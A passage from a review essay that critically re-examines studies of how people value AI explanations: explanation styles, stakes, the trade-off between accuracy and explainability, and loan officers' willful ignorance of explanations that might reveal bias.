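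This account suggests that people lacked medical knowledge. Ahn and Alikhani similarly suggest, based on the written comments, that people rely less on their own beliefs when a decision demands professional knowledge. They report only 10 comments about particular features for the bad medical result and 12 for the good one. If these figures count people, just under 10% of participants in the medical scenarios named a feature, compared with about 24% in the other four scenarios.

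The study materials could also have produced this gap. Apart from comments on demographics, the paper itemizes 103 comments about features in the loan and film scenarios. Over half of these were about browsing history, which people would expect a streaming service to use. In the medical scenarios, cholesterol and blood pressure are both plausible causes, so participants had less reason to single one out.

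Another experiment suggests that familiarity matters within medicine too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusions imply. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2022) showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar inflammation of arteries in the head. Each diagnosis came with one of three explanations or none. The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for migraine (p = 0.65). The difference was larger for temporal arteritis but still not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.09).

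Trust differed significantly between the two diseases for several versions, including the one without an explanation (p = 0.006). The diagnosis itself must therefore have affected people's answers. Temporal arteritis can also cause blindness, so Woodcock and colleagues changed the stakes as well as how familiar the disease was.

The amount of knowledge a decision requires does not fully explain the survey's result either. The good medical result requires as much medical knowledge as the bad one, but Ahn and Alikhani do not report that the comparison with another person did similarly well for the good result. Perhaps people wanted a healthy example only after learning that they were not healthy themselves. A comparison may also make a warning feel more serious without making it clearer. One participant who favoured the full case-based explanation wrote that a "detailed and comparative" explanation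 would highlight the urgency of the situation.

### The late arrival

In the driving scenario, the comparison with the participant's own past did about as well as the complete explanation. Ahn and Alikhani take this to mean that comparisons over time suit urgent decisions particularly well. A driver can take in "snow today, no snow usually" at a glance.

The wording of the scenario could also explain this result. The app tells the driver that she will arrive 20 minutes later than usual, which makes an ordinary day the point of comparison, or the "foil" in Miller's terms. The driver would naturally ask why today is different, and only the comparison with her own past answers that directly. If the app had told her that she would arrive 20 minutes after her colleague, people might have preferred a comparison with the colleague's route, even if the situation were equally urgent.

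A contrastive explanation was as popular as the complete one for the late arrival, Ahn and Alikhani's time-sensitive case. For the loan, their win-or-lose case, the two most popular explanations both contrasted refusal with approval. These results suggest the opposite of what Ahn and Alikhani write later in their paper, that contrastive explanations were less effective in time-sensitive situations and when comparing outcomes such as winning and losing.

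The statement makes more sense if it refers to particular contrasts. A comparison with another driver was not the most preferred explanation in the late-arrival scenario, and neither was a comparison with the applicant's own past in the loan scenario. On this reading, people reject contrasts that don't answer their question, and urgency has little effect.

Trapp and colleagues provide some independent support for a weaker version of the claim. Under time pressure, their participants preferred plain causal explanations to counterfactual ones. They rated the language of the causal explanations much clearer (4.24 out of 5, against 2.94) but rated the content of the two types about equally. People in a hurry may have trouble with sentences about what would have happened. The comparison with an ordinary drive contains no such sentence, so it could still work well for them.

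A selective explanation rivalled the complete one for the heart warning, which requires a high level of professional knowledge. This also qualifies Ahn and Alikhani's conclusion that people favoured selective explanations mainly in less professional contexts.

### What participants said about length and comparisons

The written comments suggest that most people thought about the quality of the text before considering comparisons. Of the 698 participants, 524 mentioned a general property of explanations. The most common words were "easy" (126 times), "clear" (66), "relevant" (38), "specific" (36) and "detailed" (34).

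People asked for easy explanations and ranked the longest ones first. These preferences can be compatible, since a text that leaves no gaps can be easy to understand, and "easy" could describe any of the six styles. Supporters of the shorter contrasts praised them for being brief and clear, while supporters of the complete explanation praised it for covering every aspect of the decision.

Only 77 people discussed comparisons in their comments. Ahn and Alikhani sorted most of these comments into six groups and calculated how the people in each group ranked the explanations on average.

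| View expressed | People | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes any comparison | 13 | Complete | Case-based, short |
| Dislikes comparison with other people | 14 | Counterfactual | Case-based, short |
| Dislikes comparison with similar people | 14 | Complete | Case-based, short |
| Likes comparison with typical or similar people | 17 | Case-based, full | Contrastive, other person |
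| Likes comparison with people who had the opposite outcome | 6 | Contrastive, other person | Case-based, short |
| Likes comparison with their own past | 4 | Contrastive, own past | Case-based, short |

The largest group liked the case-based explanations, which did poorly in the overall results. A bank that looked only at averages would drop a style that some of its customers like best. But the groups are tiny, and people's stated reasons did not always match their rankings. Those who disliked comparison with other people still ranked the contrast with another person third, ahead of the complete explanation. They may have objected to the idea of being compared but found that sentence informative.

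People who didn't mention comparisons may still have found them helpful. The survey asked for a brief reason, so they could have just called the explanation clear.

In the film scenarios, 27 participants wrote that demographic details in the explanations, such as age, sex or marital status, were unnecessary or irrelevant. Only five wrote this in the loan scenario, which makes it less likely that the complete explanation did poorly there because people suspected discrimination, although some may have felt uneasy without writing about it.

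### How the path analysis works

To find out who preferred which style, Ahn and Alikhani fitted a structural equation model to each of the six styles. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each measure of value, give a participant a 1 if she ranked the style first or second, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Estimate how her age, sex and education relate to the way she makes decisions, and how this in turn relates to her motivation, opportunity and ability.
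3. Estimate how these factors, the scenario and the three kinds of cognitive load relate to the 0 or 1.
4. Multiply the coefficients along a chain to get an indirect effect, such as that of age on preference through ability.

The first step discards a lot of information. A style that rises from last place to third still gets a 0, while one that rises from third to second changes from 0 to 1.

The coefficients are easier to judge as differences in the share of people who put a style in their top two. If people ranked at random, this share would be a third, which gives the 0-or-1 outcome a standard deviation of about 0.47. One in six participants read any given scenario, so a variable that marks a scenario has a standard deviation of about 0.37. In an ordinary linear model, a scenario coefficient of 0.12 then corresponds to

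0.12 × 0.47 / 0.37 ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percentage points. For ratings such as ability, the table gives the change that goes with one standard deviation, which is the coefficient times 0.47. These conversions are only a rough guide.

| Link | Coefficient | Approximate change in top-two share |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding (germane load) and all five values, across the styles | about 0.2 to 0.5 | 9 to 24 points |
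| Unwelcome films and preferring the contrast with one's own past | 0.12 | 15 points |
| Good medical result and finding that contrast sufficiently detailed | −0.11 | −14 points |
| Difficulty rating and preferring the counterfactual | 0.06 | 3 points |
| Difficulty rating and preferring the full case-based explanation | −0.11 | −5 points |
| Ability and finding the counterfactual understandable | −0.09 | −4 points |
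| Ability and finding the short case-based explanation useful | −0.10 | −5 points |

The scenario matters more than its small coefficients suggest, since a participant either reads it or doesn't. Ahn and Alikhani also report that the loan scenario raised ratings of the counterfactual explanation on four of the five values. People with more education, and people in either medical scenario, were more likely to find the complete explanation understandable. The positive coefficient that Ahn and Alikhani highlight for the contrast with one's own past comes from the unwelcome films, which are neither urgent nor important. This gives further reason to doubt that urgency explains that contrast's success in the driving scenario.

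Understanding has by far the strongest links, although this may be partly because the questions about germane load and understandability are worded similarly.

Personal traits have very little influence along the chains. Younger people were somewhat more likely to put off decisions (0.14), people who did so felt less able (−0.11), and ability has a coefficient of −0.10 for finding the short case-based explanation useful. The product is about 0.0015, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a bank would learn almost nothing from Dana's age about which explanation she prefers. Ahn and Alikhani describe the negative ability coefficients for the counterfactual as a positive effect, but this makes little practical difference because the ability coefficients are also small.

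The results of the six models also depend on each other, because each participant has exactly two top choices on each measure. If the loan scenario moves the counterfactual into more people's top two, other styles must drop out. Ahn and Alikhani note that the case-based explanations showed the opposite pattern to the counterfactual, and describe this as a difference in how people value them. Some of that difference would appear even if participants thought no worse of the case-based explanations.

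## Higher stakes and the public's wish for an explanation

Ahn and Alikhani's survey could not isolate the effect of stakes. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) kept the decision the same and changed how much depended on it. They also asked how much people care about AI being explainable, and whether they would accept a less accurate AI to get an explainable one.

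### Ratings of twenty applications

In Nussberger and colleagues' first study, in April 2019, 170 Americans each read short descriptions of 20 real uses of AI. They rated how important it was for each AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). An AI counted as explainable if someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half the participants read that the AI made the decisions and half that it only recommended them to a person, but this made no significant difference to the ratings.

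Two of the researchers then sorted the applications into low, medium and high stakes, and ratings rose at each step. The paper reports odds ratios of 2.15 for medium against low stakes and 3.18 for high against low. These are probably logarithms of odds ratios, because the paper's figure for high against medium is 1.03, which is 3.18 minus 2.15, whereas the odds ratio would be 3.18 divided by 2.15. If so, the odds of a higher rating were about 24 times as great for a high-stakes application as for a low-stakes one.

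In January 2021 the researchers repeated the survey with 258 people in the United States and 246 in the United Kingdom. Each sample matched its country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. The new survey used the word "understandable" instead of "explainable". Nine people who didn't know the hypotheses judged the stakes. In both countries, high-stakes applications scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones.

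The gap between parole and photo albums is large for a five-point scale, but the two differ in much more than stakes. Almost all the applications that allocated something scarce had high stakes, and none had low stakes. People may want explanations of these allocations mainly to check that they were fair.

### The same decision at high and low stakes

In their next experiment, Nussberger and colleagues therefore varied stakes and scarcity separately. They used five decisions: who gets a flu vaccine, where help goes first after a hurricane, how to handle insurance claims, whom to hire and which standby passengers get a seat. Each decision came in four versions, with high or low stakes and a scarce or plentiful resource. The researchers recruited 120 people and excluded 36 who twice failed questions about the instructions, so the results come from fairly attentive readers. The remaining 84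 participants each rated all 20 versions.

High stakes raised the rated importance of an explainable AI by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The two effects added up, with no sign that one strengthened the other. Nussberger and colleagues also report the effects as 0.33 standard deviations for stakes and 0.19 for scarcity (Cohen's *d*). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

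This supports the expectation that people want more explanation when more is at stake, because the kind of decision stayed the same while the stakes varied. However, participants were judging scenarios in which the stakes fell on other people. A frightened patient may react differently from someone imagining a flu epidemic. Nussberger and colleagues asked people to take the perspective of either an affected patient or the person responsible for the decision and found no difference, but they describe that experiment as exploratory.

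### Giving up explanations for accuracy

Participants could call an explanation extremely important without giving anything up for it. In practice, the most accurate AI systems are sometimes the hardest to explain, so a hospital or bank may have to choose between a more accurate system and one that is easier to explain.

Higher accuracy hardly reduces people's wish for an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues told 261 people about AI systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People's ratings of how much they valued explainability fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average stayed above 3.7 out of 5 even for the best system. The small drop suggests that people want explanations for more than catching mistakes.

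Their answers changed when they had to trade off accuracy against explainability. In Study 3B, 112 people moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average position was 0.36 points towards accuracy, where 0 means no preference. High stakes moved it another 0.42 points towards accuracy (*d* = 0.12). In Study 3C, with 1,344 people, the average was 0.32 points towards accuracy and high stakes added 0.28 (*d* = 0.06).

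Answers varied widely around these averages. The reported test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in both studies, so many of the answers probably favoured explainability.

High stakes thus made explanations more important to people, but also made people more willing to give them up for accuracy. Both can be true because the first question measures how much people value an explanation, and the second how much they value it compared with accuracy. Suppose Dana is applying for a $500 loan. She might rate both an explanation and a correct assessment at 3 out of 5. For a $15,000 loan, she might rate the explanation at 4 and the correct assessment at 5. She wants an explanation more than before, but if she can have only one, she will choose the correct assessment.

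The study's wording may have favoured accuracy. Participants read that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that this emphasis could have made accuracy more appealing. The explainable end of the slider was also unattractive, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it can be explained. A bank is more likely to face a choice between, say, 90% accuracy with an explanation and 92% without one. The slider doesn't measure how many percentage points of accuracy people would give up for an explanation.

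### Why side-by-side comparison enlarges the effect

Each person in Study 3B saw all four versions of every decision, while each person in Study 3C saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. Nussberger and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in Study 3C to this change.

Someone who reads only about a deadly flu has no mild flu to compare it with, and may set the slider where another person sets it for the mild one. If she reads about both, the severity stands out because little else has changed, and she may also guess that the researchers expect her to answer differently. Participants in Study 3C still had some of this contrast, because they read that the stakes could be high or low before learning which applied to them. In a further experiment, the researchers left out the range. The effect of stakes was still statistically significant, but the effect of scarcity was not.

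The format may not explain the whole drop. Study 3B recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in November 2019. Study 3C used a nationally representative sample in August 2021, after people had lived through real disputes over who should get a vaccine first.

The reported values of *d* also look too low. A difference of 0.85 points equals 0.33 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is about 2.6, but the standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot exceed 2. The researchers may have used a different formula. The last column of the table gives each raw effect divided by a standard deviation of the answers. For Study 2, that standard deviation (1.24) comes from the similar American survey of January 2021, and for the other studies it comes from the test statistics.

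| Study | People | Versions each person saw | Effect of high stakes | Reported *d* | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | All four | 0.85 points more important to be explainable | 0.33 | About 0.7 |
| 3B | 112 | All four | 0.42 points towards accuracy | 0.12 | About 0.3 |
| 3C | 1,344 | One | 0.28 points towards accuracy | 0.06 | About 0.2 |

On this calculation, the effect on the trade-off fell by about a third between Studies 3B and 3C, rather than by half, though the effect is small either way.

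Which design is more realistic depends on who is judging. Dana is refused one loan and doesn't compare it with a smaller one, so her position resembles that of a participant in Study 3C. A legislator deciding which uses of AI should require explanations compares those uses side by side, and will probably see a bigger difference between them than the people affected do.

### Two citizens' juries

Survey participants answer within minutes. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave 36 members of the British public five days. They ran one jury of 18 people in Manchester and another in Coventry. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI in small groups and then voted anonymously for one of three systems:

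- System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert.
- System B was as accurate as a human expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how.
- System C was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
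| Recruiting for a job | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

Stakes alone can't account for this pattern, so something about the kind of decision must have mattered too. The criminal justice decision could shape an offender's future, yet only eight jurors chose the most accurate system. Parole also received the highest rating for explainability in Nussberger and colleagues' first survey.

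In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors said they valued explanations because a rejected applicant or an offender could learn from them and do better. Actionable explanations had a similar appeal in Ahn and Alikhani's loan scenario. Jurors also worried more about biased data in these two scenarios. Some doubted that an AI could predict reoffending at all, and an accurate system is less attractive to people who question whether there is a correct answer.

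The jurors also considered who benefits from accuracy. A correct stroke diagnosis helps the patient. In recruitment, they thought accuracy mainly helped the recruitment companies' reputations, and they doubted there was always one best person for the job. Dana's case is similar, because predicting defaults more accurately may only make the bank more confident in refusing her.

One juror compared the kidney decision to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". That describes the patient who gets the kidney. A patient whom the system has passed over for the third time might well want to know why, and the jury might have voted differently if the scenario had centred on her.

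The need for professional knowledge may also have made jurors more willing to accept an unexplained medical decision. One juror noted that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Similarly, Nussberger and colleagues found tentative evidence that people who thought a decision required more human expertise gave more weight to accuracy relative to explainability. Doctors may see this differently, because they have to answer for the decision. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although the choice didn't involve giving up any accuracy.

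Van der Veer and colleagues point out a weakness in the comparison between healthcare and the other scenarios. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney, while in the others they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts. Jurors also influenced each other during the discussions, so the 36 votes carry less information than 36 independent answers. In the recruitment scenario, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B.

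Choosing between accuracy and explanation is not always necessary, because simple models sometimes perform as well as complex ones. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that developers could show users the results of both kinds of model.

### Skin cancer, car insurance and social media

In the German study *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025) looked at medical and financial stakes separately. In early 2024, they described three AI systems to 215 people, who rated how important it was to understand each system's decision, from 0 to 10. The average was 7.31 for a system that checked skin for cancer, 7.56 for one that set the price of car insurance and 6.20 for one that chose what to show in a social media feed.

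Both of the more serious decisions scored significantly higher than social media. The difference between cancer and car insurance was not significant (*p* = 0.72), although a missed cancer can kill and an unfair premium costs money. Perhaps people distinguish decisions that matter from those that don't, and make few finer distinctions. They may also have more reason to suspect an insurer, which profits from a higher premium, than a skin-checking app, whose users and makers both want the right answer. Liebherr and colleagues didn't ask about suspicion, so this is a guess.

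Overall, the three scenarios differed only slightly. Kendall's *W* was 0.11, on a scale from 0 (no consistent difference) to 1 (complete agreement about the order). Even the social media feed scored above the middle of the rating scale. Everyone rated all three systems, which may have enlarged the differences. Only nine people had used such a system for skin checks, and only six for car insurance.

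Liebherr and colleagues expected people with better working memory to want more explanation, because they could handle it more easily. They measured working memory by asking participants to remember where numbers had appeared on a grid. Memory scores were almost unrelated to the wish for an explanation in all three scenarios, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.01. How much explanation people want may therefore be a poor guide to how much they can take in, although the study didn't test whether anyone understood an explanation.

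People may also avoid an explanation that they consider important. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that in healthcare, criminal justice and finance, people need explanations they can act on but may avoid those that reveal distressing risks. People asked to imagine a skin check have no real result to fear, so they have no reason to avoid the explanation. To test whether patients avoid explanations, researchers would have to offer them an explanation of a real result and record who reads it.

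### Explanations compared with other qualities

Two surveys from 2026 covered explanations along with other things people want from AI. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans for their own examples of low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI. Participants mostly named films and restaurants for low stakes and medicine for high stakes. They then rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI in each case.

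| Quality of the AI | Increase from low to high stakes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation | 0.80 | 0.57 to 1.05 |
| Corrects errors and biases | 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| Lets the user adjust how it decides | 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Decides as the user would | 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.62 |

Explanations show the largest increase, but this doesn't mean people valued them above accuracy. The confidence intervals, which indicate how precise the estimates are, overlap considerably. Accuracy may also have had less room to rise if people already rated it highly for choosing a restaurant. No one had to give up one quality for another, so the result is compatible with Nussberger and colleagues' finding that people prefer accuracy when they have to choose.

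The design also made a difference in ratings more likely, because participants rated the same qualities twice, first under the label "low stakes" and then under "high stakes". This made the contrast even plainer than in Study 3B. People could also see the explanation before using the AI. For Dana, this would be an account of the bank's scoring rule before she applied, rather than reasons for her refusal.

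In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) found that stakes may change what people want to know about an AI. In their survey, 250 ordinary users of generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) picked the three most useful kinds of information about an AI, first for a low-stakes question and then for a question about health. The share who chose a statement of what the system should and shouldn't be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Sources, plain-language explanations and indications of the AI's confidence were popular in both cases.

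Because everyone had to pick exactly three, the survey can't show whether people wanted more information about health overall. The answers do suggest that a patient may want to know whether she should be asking a chatbot at all, which none of Ahn and Alikhani's six explanation styles covers.

The professionals in the survey saw different high-stakes scenarios. People who build AI products had to choose a model for one, and the share who picked at least one item about governance, such as independent audits or training data, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers had to judge a chatbot's answer for a policy briefing, and their choices barely changed. Smith and colleagues conclude that the task is an important influence on what a person wants to know, alongside the stakes.

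### Stakes and trust in financial advice

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha examined how stakes affect trust in advice that comes with reasons in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (September 2026). They wrote eight financial scenarios that varied in whether the stakes were high or low, whether the outcome depended on unpredictable events, and whether an accepted financial principle could settle the question. One low-stakes scenario was about renting a shared or a private home, and a high-stakes one was about having too much money in a single stock.

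The 285 participants, all American adults, each judged advice in four scenarios. The recommendation for each scenario stayed the same, but its wording varied to resemble that of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online community. High stakes raised people's worry that the advice could be harmful or misleading by 0.44 standard deviations. High stakes also lowered ratings of the advice's readability, reasoning and fit with the situation by 0.24 standard deviations, but lowered trust by only 0.11.

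Kapadia and colleagues then tested whether the links between people's judgements and their trust changed with the stakes. For example, the same amount of worry might reduce trust more when a lot of money is involved. A statistical model that let these links differ by stakes did not fit significantly better than one that kept them the same (*p* = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests).

The data fit the simpler account well. Multiplying the change in each judgement by its link with trust and adding the products gives about −0.11, which is the whole drop in trust. This suggests that people worry more at high stakes, but that their worry is linked to trust about as strongly as it is at low stakes. The researchers caution that participants gave all these ratings together, so the links may not be causal.

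The test doesn't rule out a difference, though. Its *p*-value before the correction was about 0.04, just under the usual threshold. The corresponding result for people's willingness to follow the advice was far from significant (*p* = 0.74).

Each combination of features also had only one scenario, so the high-stakes decisions may have seemed riskier because of other details in those scenarios. Kapadia and colleagues found that people preferred the financial planner's style overall, but they didn't report whether this preference depended on the stakes. Participants only imagined following the advice, and none stood to lose money by trusting it.

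## Loan officers with their own money at stake

Most people in the surveys on stakes judged decisions that affected someone else, and their answers had no consequences for them. But a loan officer's own pay may depend on whether borrowers repay. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested how such pay affects people's interest in explanations. Participants allocated real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's risk predictions, and some earned a bonus only if the money was repaid. The bonus changed the participants' own stakes, while the borrowers had the same amount at stake in both groups.

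### Two ways of paying for the same decision

In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender. They read about two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk. They could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. Chan registered the design before collecting data and planned for 2,500 participants from Prolific.

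According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, people with neutral pay received a $0.50 bonus whatever happened to the loan, and people with "lender-aligned" pay received $1.00 if the borrower repaid. Lender-aligned pay is the better deal for anyone who thinks repayment is more likely than not.

The officer's stake was one dollar, far less than the borrower's $10,000. The lender also acted on a participant's choice only if her response was drawn at random, so she knew her choice might affect nobody.

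The experiment compares people who have a financial interest in the outcome with people who have none. Those whose bonus depends on repayment have a reason to favour the safer borrower, while those with a fixed bonus lose nothing by approving both. To test the size of the stake alone, Chan would have had to tie both bonuses to repayment and make one larger.

### Seeking predictions and skipping explanations

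In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Some explanations described in general terms how a neural network predicts risk. Others also included a feature-based display made with SHAP, a method that adds each input to every possible combination of the other inputs and averages the resulting changes in the prediction. One version of the display covered only financial facts, and another also covered race and gender.

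Participants whose pay depended on loan repayment were more likely than the neutrally paid group to look at the AI's prediction and less likely to look at its explanation. The difference was clearest when the offer hinted that the explanation would show whether the AI had used race and gender. The Harvard Business School AI Institute puts this gap at about 10 percentage points, while Altiorem puts it at 8.8 points, or 19.5%. Altiorem's two figures are consistent if about 45% of the neutrally paid group skipped the explanation (8.8 / 0.195 ≈ 45), compared with about 54% of the group whose pay depended on repayment.

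On these figures, nearly half of the people with no money at stake in the loan also ignored the explanation, so pay accounts for only part of the avoidance. The rest may come from indifference, lack of time or confidence in the score.

Participants who saw an explanation showing that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. This implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three quarters still followed the AI.

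These results suggest why a loan officer whose pay depends on repayment might prefer not to see the AI's explanation. If she learns that the AI marked down a borrower for being a woman, she may feel obliged to approve the loan and risk losing her dollar. If she sees only the risk score, she can refuse the loan and tell herself that she was following the score. Chan interprets this avoidance as willful ignorance, which means staying uninformed on purpose to act in one's own interest without feeling unfair.

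Chan also let participants pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus. They took away 13.3% of the earnings of participants who were paid based on loan repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

### Hiding race and gender

People whose pay depended on loan repayment might also skip explanations because they want to finish quickly or think the explanations add nothing once they have the score. To separate these motives from willful ignorance, Chan showed some participants the same decision but replaced the borrowers' race and gender with a trivial detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

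Haste and indifference should produce a gap between the pay groups in both versions, because both explanations take the same time to read and are equally unhelpful for predicting repayment, whereas willful ignorance should produce a gap only when the explanation might reveal discrimination. The gap almost vanished in the phone-number version, which supports Chan's account.

The phone numbers could also have narrowed the gap by making the AI look broken. Repayment-paid participants would have had a good reason to check an AI that judged borrowers by their phone numbers, because their bonus depended on its predictions. This might have drawn them towards the explanation without any change in their moral motives. But the gap also faded when the offer described the explanation as purely financial, which doesn't suggest a broken AI.

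The participants were members of the public who briefly played the role of loan officer. Bank employees may have larger bonuses and more practice at ignoring uncomfortable facts, but they also answer to auditors and must follow laws against discrimination. They could therefore avoid such facts more or less than the participants did.

### An employment gap and the price of an explanation

People may also pass up explanations because they don't see how useful the explanations are. In a separate experiment, Chan asked participants to guess whether a past borrower had repaid a loan and paid them a bonus for a correct guess. Because the loan was over, the borrower had nothing at stake, and participants had no fairness dilemma to avoid.

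The AI had labelled the borrower "high risk", and the application showed a two-year gap in employment. Participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. They stated the most they would pay, and they bought the explanation at a randomly drawn price only if that price was no higher than their bid. An honest bid was best because overbidding could make them pay more than the explanation was worth to them, and underbidding could make them miss a bargain.

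After the first bid, participants learned from a free note that the borrower had spent the two-year employment gap in an accredited training programme and had not been fired. The AI had been trained on data in which gaps usually meant job loss, so it would have wrongly treated this one as a job loss. Participants then bid again.

The note makes the explanation more useful, as an invented example shows. Suppose the employment gap produces half of such high-risk labels and heavy debt produces the other half. Before the participant gets the note, the chance of default is 70% in both cases. She should guess "defaulted" whichever factor the explanation gives, so the explanation doesn't help her guess.

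Once she knows about the training, the two cases differ. If the gap produced the label, the chance of repayment is now, say, 80%, but if debt produced it, the chance of default is still 70%. With the explanation, she can choose the better guess in each case and will be right

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75%

of the time. Without it, her best guess is "repaid", which is right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55% of the time. If a correct guess earns $1, the explanation is worth 20 cents to her.

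Participants' bids fell by 25.6% after the note, when they should have risen. Perhaps participants thought the note had explained the gap, and overlooked that they still didn't know whether the gap had caused the label. Among participants who went through a short guide to the two cases, bids rose by 23.7%. If both changes are measured from the first bid, someone who first offered 20 cents would have dropped to about 15 cents without the guide and risen to about 25 cents with it.

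Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, planned for everyone to bid first without the note and then with it. Fading curiosity could therefore explain some of the fall in bids, but not why the guided group, which bid in the same order, offered more the second time. People may also have inferred from the guide that the researcher considered the explanation valuable. A study could test this by giving people the same guide where the note makes no difference and checking whether their bids stay the same.

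Loan officers often have private information of this kind. If Dana has been in her job for only eight months because she left the previous one to finish a qualification, an officer who has spoken to her may know the reason, but the bank's scoring rule does not include it. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that uses both AI recommendations and loan officers' decisions to lend to small businesses. The officers added more to profits, beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved, when decisions involved more "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to numbers. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

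### What it costs to check an AI

A bonus could also make an officer more careful, since she has more to lose by following a mistaken AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they gain from a correct answer, and accept its answer unchecked when the gain isn't worth the effort.

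Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn a similar idea into a formula. Let *P*(AI) be the chance that the AI is right and *P*(H) the chance that the person would be right on her own. She gains γ from a correct decision and loses β from a wrong one, and working out the answer herself costs effort worth λ. Accepting the AI's answer is then the better choice for her whenever

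*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose a loan officer would judge 80% of applications correctly by herself, the AI judges 75% correctly, and she values the effort of a careful review at $5. If she gains $20 from a correct decision and loses $10 from a wrong one, the threshold above which the AI is accurate enough to accept without review is 0.80 − 5/30, or about 0.63. The AI's accuracy is above that, so she does best by accepting its answer, even though she is more accurate. If the gain and the loss add up to $300, the threshold rises to about 0.78 and the review becomes worthwhile.

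This formula includes only the officer's own gains and losses. Dana's need for a new roof doesn't change the threshold unless the officer cares about her or the bank ties the officer's pay to treating her correctly. The officer may therefore have little reason to check a decision even when the stakes for the applicant are very high.

An explanation can help by making an AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI usually picked the right one. In some versions, a highlighted path led to the AI's chosen exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. They measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

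The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest, where solving the maze alone was hard work. Written directions ("left, up, right") were so tedious to follow that they reduced overreliance no more than showing only the AI's answer. Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the path was coloured blue after it crossed a wall, but only 15 people saw that version.

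Higher rewards also reduced overreliance. In an experiment with the largest mazes, each of 114 people earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. In the statistical model, the higher reward had an estimated effect of 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46) and the highlighted path 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), so making errors easy to see did more than raising the pay fiftyfold. The reward's effect may depend on the design, because everyone received both pay levels and could compare them.

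Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued the explanations. In their study, 76 people repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. People gave up about 19 more credits, or roughly 2 cents, for a highlighted path than for written directions. They recognized the value of an explanation that visibly saved them work, whereas Chan's participants had to think through two hypothetical cases to recognize the value of theirs.

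A reward for correct answers encouraged checking in the mazes, but Chan's repayment bonus discouraged people from opening explanations. This may be because discovering a wrong path could only increase a maze-solver's earnings, while discovering discrimination could persuade a loan officer to give up money. The cost-benefit account can explain both results if moral discomfort counts as a cost. But researchers would then have to measure that discomfort separately, because otherwise the account could explain any choice after the fact.

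### A month's income for a correct answer

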